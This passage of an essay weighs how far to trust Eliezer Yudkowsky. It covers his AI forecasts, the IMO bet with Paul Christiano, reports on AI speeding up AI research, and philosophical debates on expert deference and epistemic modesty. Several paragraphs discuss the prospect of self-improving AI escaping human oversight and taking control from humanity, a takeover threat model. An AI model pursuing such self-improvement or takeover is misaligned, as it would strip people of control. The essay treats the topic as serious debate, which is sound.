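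That is also more hardware than the basement scenario assumes. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's models, so the largest may have used more, and guessed that one of the models below the limit took the equivalent of about 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Finding the insights also depends on hardware. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements do little in small training runs and become useful only in large ones. A small team with a few computers could have tested such an idea and discarded it.

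Yudkowsky was right that ideas would matter enormously, but he has been wrong, at least so far, in thinking that a few deep ones would make up for a small team's lack of hardware.

The take-off is harder to judge. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predict text they haven't seen. The models' error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks more efficient use of computing power is a very large part of the wider speed-up in AI research. The change is sharp, but it shows up over months and across several models, at a closely watched company.

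AI is also helping to build AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, says METR credits AI with 80% of the past year's speed-up in Anthropic's research, but he argues that the share falls below half once you count the extra computing power Anthropic gave its researchers. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said that no AI could yet design and develop its own successor unaided, and that such an AI wasn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Yudkowsky's feedback loop has therefore started in a weak form that still involves people, and nobody knows whether it will accelerate out of control.

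### What went his way

Garfinkel names Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom as the two people most responsible for developing and popularising concern about AI risk. That concern is no longer unusual. Kaplan writes that because his company is so uncertain about alignment (getting AI to want what its makers intend), "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies agree on limits they won't cross until they can monitor their systems better. Yudkowsky was worrying about self-improving AI two decades earlier, when few people took it seriously. The companies' worry suggests that he picked an important problem early, though it doesn't show that disaster is coming.

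Paul Christiano, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about a great deal, published a list of their agreements and disagreements in 2022. He agrees with Yudkowsky's central claim that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently taking control away from humanity. One of Garfinkel's critics called the list "a significant testament" to Yudkowsky's record, and Garfinkel thought it was more useful than his own post.

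Christiano and Yudkowsky have also made a bet, with no money at stake. Christiano expects smoother progress than Yudkowsky does. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, he said Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, had been. The two men looked for something they could test soon and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put his own probability of an AI winning gold between 2022 and 2025 at under 8%, and Yudkowsky's at over 16%. He gave an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

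In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google achieved gold-medal scores on the International Math Olympiad. Christiano conceded, and the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolved to "yes" that December. Neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem, which was consistent with Christiano's forecast of a 4% chance that an AI would. He had said in advance that he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem.

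Yudkowsky won, but not by much. His forecast of 16% still meant that an AI probably wouldn't win gold, and one commenter believed that most people who work in deep learning would have given a higher probability. Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, so he earned one bit of credit under their scoring rule. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. One bit could in theory double the weight you give Yudkowsky relative to Christiano. Christiano agreed that this was too much in practice, since neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

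Christiano also said that people would learn little about the nature of intelligence from the result. But he expected it to raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden take-off from 30% to about 50%. Both are big changes toward Yudkowsky's view.

### The untested claims, and what forecasts say about philosophy

Yudkowsky's most important claim, that superhuman AI will kill everyone, can't earn him any credit, because no one would survive to see it confirmed. Some of his other disagreements with Christiano are nearly as hard to judge. He thinks it less likely than Christiano does that, before the world ends, the world economy will double within four years, or that anyone will spend $10 trillion on training a single model. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky would find it hard to win a bet on growth before 2045 unless the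 world ended. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could take a real risk, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

Yudkowsky's bad forecast about nanotechnology is poor evidence about whether he is right on Newcomb's problem, because it depended on facts about chemistry and engineering, and he made it seven years before he began most of his philosophical writing. The Olympiad result is also poor evidence about his philosophy, since someone can judge the pace of AI well and still misread David Chalmers. The early forecasts do suggest that he tends to go from an appealing argument to near-certainty without allowing for what it might leave out, as he also did with quantum mechanics. But two cherry-picked forecasts from his early twenties can't establish that on their own.

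The coherence argument is more relevant because its mistake is philosophical and much like the one in his argument about zombies. He left out, among other things, the premise that physics fully explains what people do when he argued about zombies, and the premise that AI systems will care about outcomes when he argued about coherence. Both premises are plausible, and he may turn out to be right about AI. But someone who took the coherence argument on trust would have thought that mathematics had settled a question that depends on how companies train their models.

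## How much weight a record like this should carry

Most people can't check an argument about counterpossibles or coherence theorems, so they have to decide how much it matters that Yudkowsky finds it convincing. Debates about trusting experts usually start from the problem of people trusting them too little. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* begins with the large numbers of people who reject what specialists agree on about climate change, vaccines and economics. Many of Yudkowsky's readers trust him, an outsider, over the specialists, and people who know his work well disagree about how far they should.

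### Four answers

Adelstein would give Yudkowsky's opinion almost no weight. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, he divides thinkers into innovators, who have clever new ideas but are often wrong, and systematizers, who reliably reach true beliefs on many subjects. He counts Yudkowsky as an innovator, like Robin Hanson, and thinks readers mistake him for a systematizer. His model systematizer is the blogger Scott Alexander, whose conclusions about the drug ivermectin he trusts without having researched them. This choice is awkward because Adelstein himself says Alexander seems to revere Yudkowsky, though Alexander also finds him overconfident. Anyone who defers to Alexander will therefore indirectly give Yudkowsky some weight.

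Garfinkel would give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no more weight than those of other thoughtful, well-informed people. After a long discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, he conceded that he hadn't properly supported this. He had listed some of Yudkowsky's bad forecasts and acknowledged that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk longer than anyone, but he hadn't explained how to weigh one against the other. He would defer more to pioneers, other things being equal, but he thought other evidence could outweigh that. For example, the first person to take seriously the idea that covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. People can be early because they became confident before the evidence justified it, and those who were persuaded later have at least shown that they can change their minds.

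Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident and that many people rely on him too much. But he thought most people underestimate how rare it is to come up with important new ideas, because hindsight makes the arguments for AI risk look easy to invent. After correcting for the overconfidence, Ngo would shift his own views in the general direction of Yudkowsky's more than towards almost anyone else's. He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously.

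Yudkowsky would rather people judged the arguments. He advises them to spend most of their time on the question itself, less on how reliable they and various authorities are, and very little on how to reason about reliability. This doesn't help someone who can't follow the argument, but it avoids a problem with deferring. *Dangers of deference* (2022) points out that people who borrow an opinion don't get the detailed thinking behind it, so they can't use it well or revise it correctly when new evidence comes in. Someone who learned from Yudkowsky only that zombies are impossible wouldn't know how to assess Chalmers's reply.

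### Ngo and Shah on what deference is for

Rohin Shah, whose criticism of coherence arguments Garfinkel had cited, thought Ngo was describing what researchers need. Someone looking for new ideas can ignore exact probabilities, but they matter to a funder deciding whether to move nearly all the money for pandemic prevention into AI safety.

Ngo replied that even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, that would rarely change a grant decision in such an uncertain field. Shah thought the differences were far larger. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing everyone at something like 99.99%. At that probability, work to prevent a pandemic that could end humanity would keep only one ten-thousandth of its value, because it matters only in futures where AI doesn't kill everyone. Shah put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 50%, which would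 reduce the work's value by less than half. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95%, which would still leave the work with only a twentieth of its value.

Ngo answered that people should defer to whole worldviews, with a correction for overconfidence, rather than adopt Yudkowsky's probabilities one at a time. Under this approach, someone who accepts Yudkowsky's view of how dangerous AI is should also consider his view that extra funding can do little to reduce the danger.

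He illustrated this with a proposal to fund an organisation that would support Yudkowsky's own work. He assumed that its value depended mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's central claims were true, which he put at 10% and supposed Yudkowsky would put at 90%. He halved Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and gave the result 30% of the weight:

0.3 × (0.9 × 0.5) + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

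By Ngo's own estimate the project scores 0.1, so deferring to Yudkowsky roughly doubles its value. Ngo considered that a small difference.

Shah called this a "crazy way" to compare charities. Suppose one person is 70% sure that the advocates of treating children for worms are right, and another is 50% sure. They could still disagree about the treatment's value by more than a factor of 1.4, because they also need to estimate how much good it would do and compare that with what else the money could buy.

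Ngo's method gives different results depending on whether Yudkowsky's estimate is lower or higher than your own. If you think humanity has a 50% chance of surviving AI, and you give 30% of the weight to someone who thinks it has almost no chance, your estimate falls only to 35%. Pandemic work therefore keeps 70% of its value, and Ngo is right that partial deference removes Shah's factor of 10,000. But if Ngo had scored the project at 0.001 instead of 0.1, the same calculation would have given about 0.136, more than a hundred times his own score. The weight you give Yudkowsky therefore matters most when he strongly favours something you consider nearly worthless.

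Ngo then proposed working out what you should do according to each worldview, and dividing your money and time among those plans. Shah agreed that this was reasonable, and that most of his earlier calculations didn't apply to it. He still thought the weights mattered a lot, because cutting someone's share from 50% to 30% redirects a fifth of your money and time.

To set the weights, Ngo wanted to ask how well a person's past advice would have worked out. He imagined a forecaster who rightly predicts that computing power will drive AI progress, but only because he thinks everything is predetermined and nobody can change the future. His forecasts would be excellent, but he would have no idea what anyone should do. Shah agreed that past advice was a better guide in principle but thought it was very hard to assess. He scored three options out of ten:

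| What you could judge someone by | How easy it is to assess | How closely it tracks future impact |
|---|---|---|
| Their stated beliefs | 5 | 3 |
| The coherence of their worldview | 3 | 2 |
| How well their past advice would have worked | 1 | 7 |

Ngo gave coherence a 5 for tracking impact. He also thought Yudkowsky's past advice was fairly easy to assess, because its main effect was to get people working on AI safety much earlier. Shah agreed that this was probably good, but had heard of several machine learning researchers who dismissed the subject as "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky".

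Ngo found it ironic that settling how far to defer to Yudkowsky required a theory of ideal cooperative decision-making, since Yudkowsky was probably the person he trusted most on that subject.

A critic in *making decisions using multiple worldviews* thinks Ngo's approach goes in "totally the wrong direction". The critic argues that a worldview contains strong claims about only a few things, so on most questions at most one of the worldviews you are considering is very informative. That seems right about Yudkowsky's philosophy, because his views on Newcomb's problem could be sound even if he is wrong about pigs. Ngo's approach is also designed for making choices, so someone who just wants to know whether zombies are possible has no budget to divide and can use it only to decide what to read.

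### Modest epistemology and its critics

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky attacks modest epistemology, the view that you should give little weight to your own reasoning when equally or better informed people disagree. A 2017 review of the book loosely describes modesty as reluctance to believe you know better than the average person.

Yudkowsky's case is partly about incentives. Traders who spot a mispriced share can make money by correcting the price, so an amateur should hardly ever expect to beat the market. But nobody gets rich by correcting a central bank's mistakes, so an amateur who listens to the right economists may sometimes know better than the bank. He wants people to look at how each field works before deciding how much to defer to it.

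He also argues that being modest means ignoring evidence. Modest people often point out that most of those who think they reason unusually well are mistaken. Yudkowsky replies that you should also consider what else you know about yourself, such as whether you have studied probability and practised correcting particular biases. As an example, he supposes that people are dreaming in about a third of the moments when they believe they are awake. If you considered only your belief that you're awake, you would have to give yourself a 33% chance of being asleep. But being awake is also much more detailed and orderly than dreaming, and you are entitled to use that evidence too.

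Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues for a very strong kind of modesty, in which your own conviction counts for no more than that of one other person who is equally well placed to judge. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their reasons, but Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this would settle on about 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too, since neither has reason to think the other is the one who is mistaken. If Adam went above 60% because the leaves look convincing to him, he would be counting the leaves twice, because his 80% already includes them.

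Yudkowsky's dream example doesn't damage this view. Lewis lets people give more weight to those who are better informed or more skilled, so he doesn't have to treat all confident people alike. He only denies that an opinion deserves extra weight just because it's yours.

Yudkowsky does better with his question about God. He once asked an advocate of modesty why he didn't believe in God when most people do, and the man answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky wanted to know why he couldn't dismiss rival interpretations of quantum mechanics in the same way. Lewis, who answers more fully, gives theism a 10% chance. He discounts most believers because they didn't reach their belief independently, and philosophers of religion because religious people are more likely to take up the subject. These corrections are sensible, but he has to use his own judgement to make them, and he admits that this starts to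 look like the personal reasoning modesty was meant to replace.

Lewis is more persuasive about what it takes to dismiss experts. He argues that pointing out their biases isn't enough unless you can also say how *you* are better. Academic philosophers may face bad incentives, but they still gain by making good arguments, and they know far more than an amateur who may share their biases. He says the people he hears praised as good contrarians are, like venture capitalists, right more often than chance would predict but still wrong more often than right. He concludes that when one of them attacks the consensus, you should become less confident in it but not switch sides.

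Lewis also suggests that anyone who thinks they have an insight the experts lack can test it by publishing it and seeing whether the experts change their minds. Almost no academic decision theorists have accepted Yudkowsky's decision theories. That counts against the theories, though less than it would if more academics had studied them.

The main problem with strong modesty is that most epistemologists reject it, so Lewis would have to give it up if he followed his own advice. He makes an exception for beliefs about modesty itself, which he concedes is inelegant. This exception also means that he trusts his own reasoning over the specialists' on one hotly disputed question, as Yudkowsky does on many.

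Yudkowsky defers to some people. He once spent about two months on a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs (money or effort they can't get back), while his colleague Anna Salamon wanted to find volunteers and improvise a class. The script failed badly. Salamon had heard his reasons and still disagreed, and she was right, so he became much more hesitant to disagree with her. He defers to Nick Bostrom in a similar way. A reader applying the same standard to Yudkowsky would ask how often he had turned out to be right after the two of them had heard each other's reasons, but few of his readers have ever argued with him.

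Lewis complains that the communities around LessWrong and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) preach independent thinking but then agree with a few admired leaders. Modesty doesn't support this deference, because it requires consulting everyone who is well informed.

### Trusting people you can't check

Philosophers disagree about what you should do with your own reasons once you have found someone more reliable. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's belief should replace your own reasons, an idea she adapts from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. If a doctor is right more often than you are, and you overrule her whenever your own reasons feel strong, you will probably do worse than if you always agreed with her. In a similar example from Lewis, looking at a sundial adds practically nothing once you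 have read an atomic clock.

Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have set aside all their own reasons can't notice when an authority has said something absurd or monstrous. She would treat experts as advisers, whose opinions you weigh along with everything else you know. Her approach suits Yudkowsky's readers better, because replacing your reasons with his makes sense only if he is far more reliable than you are on the subject, and people dispute that he is. A reader who replaced her reasons with his on the question of pigs would have to ignore everything she knew about how an injured pig behaves.

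In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence, which a newcomer to functional decision theory could apply like this:

| Goldman's evidence | What the newcomer would find |
|---|---|
| How well each side argues | Schwarz and MacAskill give detailed objections. Demski wrote the fullest reply to MacAskill and conceded some points |
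| Whether other experts agree | Almost no academic decision theorists accept the theory, though some AI researchers do |
| What third parties think of each expert, including credentials | Yudkowsky has no degree and a journal rejected the paper, but Gary Drescher praised the earlier version |
| Interests and biases | Yudkowsky is defending his own theory, and Schwarz favours its main rival |
| Track record | Nobody has an agreed way to mark answers to Newcomb's problem |

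Goldman recognized that how well someone argues is a risky guide to their reliability, because a quick and fluent answer may only show skill at debating. Yudkowsky writes unusually well, so judging him this way may make him look more reliable than he is. Credentials are also a poor guide, because they can make a self-taught thinker look less reliable than he is.

Goldman put more hope in track records. You may not be able to follow an astronomer's calculations, but you can see whether an eclipse happens when she said it would. Decision theory doesn't offer a comparable test. But philosophers also make claims about what other philosophers think, and newcomers can often check those. Even someone who doesn't know whether zombies are possible can read Chalmers's comment that he doesn't hold the view Yudkowsky attributed to him. Schwarz also found errors in what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about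 CDT and EDT, though it takes more background to confirm them. This part of Yudkowsky's record is poor, and it gives newcomers good reason not to learn his opponents' views from him.

In a 2019 paper, Nathan Ballantyne called it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgement on a field where they lack expertise. A typical trespasser is a distinguished scientist who makes confident pronouncements on philosophy. Ballantyne thinks such people should usually be much less confident than they are, since they may not know what evidence they are missing. He considers the defence that a trespasser's skills carry over to the new field. Yudkowsky relied on something like this defence when he cited his expertise on self-reflection against scientists who study animal minds. His skills may carry over, but he would need to show that they do, and his guessing at the scientists' evidence without reading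 it suggests otherwise.

The charge of trespassing is weaker in decision theory, where Yudkowsky has worked for many years. Neither MacAskill nor Adelstein claims to be an expert in decision theory. Questions about how to design an AI's decision-making also belong to several fields, so a philosopher who answers them without knowing computer science may be trespassing too.

### What his endorsement is worth

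Whether someone is often wrong and whether their endorsement is evidence are different questions. Imagine 100 claims that specialists reject, of which 10 are true after all. Two contrarians go through the list:

| | Selective contrarian | Indiscriminate contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| True claims endorsed | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False claims endorsed | 18 of 90 | 54 of 90 |
| Share of endorsed claims that are true | 25% | 10% |

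The selective contrarian is wrong about three out of four claims he endorses. Still, he endorses 60% of the true claims and only 20% of the false ones, so his endorsement triples the odds that a claim is true, from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3. That raises its probability from 10% to 25%. The indiscriminate contrarian endorses true and false claims at the same rate, so his endorsement leaves the probability at 10%. If he endorsed false claims at a higher rate than true ones, his endorsement would lower it.

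Adelstein could therefore be right that Yudkowsky is frequently wrong when he opposes experts, but mistaken to conclude that Yudkowsky's opinion is almost worthless. Whether Adelstein is mistaken depends on how many false claims Yudkowsky has considered and rejected, which is hard to find out because people seldom write essays about ideas they dismissed. It also depends on which claims you count. Yudkowsky rejects astrology and creationism, but so do nearly all educated people, so those cases don't show that he is better than anyone else at judging hard questions.

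A critic who wanted five embarrassing examples could find them in either contrarian's record. Selected examples show that somebody makes mistakes of a certain kind, but not how often. Garfinkel later explained that he formed a bad impression of Yudkowsky's forecasts while reading old papers and mailing lists, then used the first examples that came to mind. Adelstein's evidence is a little better because he says he found the same problem on almost every subject he knew about, but he describes only three cases in detail. Admirers also select their examples when they list Yudkowsky's successes.

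### Whether specialists' opinions are independent

How much you should doubt Yudkowsky at the outset depends on how much the specialists' agreement is worth. In the 2020 survey, about 35 of the 48 decision theorists favoured taking both boxes and about 10 favoured taking one. Suppose each is right just 55% of the time and decides independently. The majority's lead of 25 would then multiply the odds in favour of two-boxing by (0.55 ÷ 0.45)²⁵, or about 150. If they had all picked up the answer from the same teacher, their agreement would be worth no more than the teacher's opinion, which at the same accuracy would multiply the odds by only about 1.2.

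Goldman illustrated this point with a guru whose followers would believe him whether or not he was right, so having more of them adds no evidence that he is. Decision theorists differ from those followers because they build careers by finding faults in each other's arguments. But they read many of the same papers, and students who find causal reasoning compelling may be more likely to enter the field. Nobody knows where between the two figures the real value of their agreement lies.

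Supporters of causal decision theory and evidential decision theory disagree with each other, but both reject functional decision theory, so their rejection is harder to explain by shared loyalty to a theory. Even so, both groups learned to judge an act by what the agent knows when she chooses, which is the assumption Yudkowsky questions.

The same difficulty applies to his supporters. Many learned about Newcomb's problem from his essays, so their agreement with him on one-boxing adds little evidence. One commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested counting Nate Soares as a second opinion on AI risk, since he came to the subject much later and reached very similar conclusions. Another replied that someone who disagreed with Yudkowsky was unlikely to have become director of MIRI. Soares's support for functional decision theory isn't independent evidence either, since he developed the theory with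 Yudkowsky.
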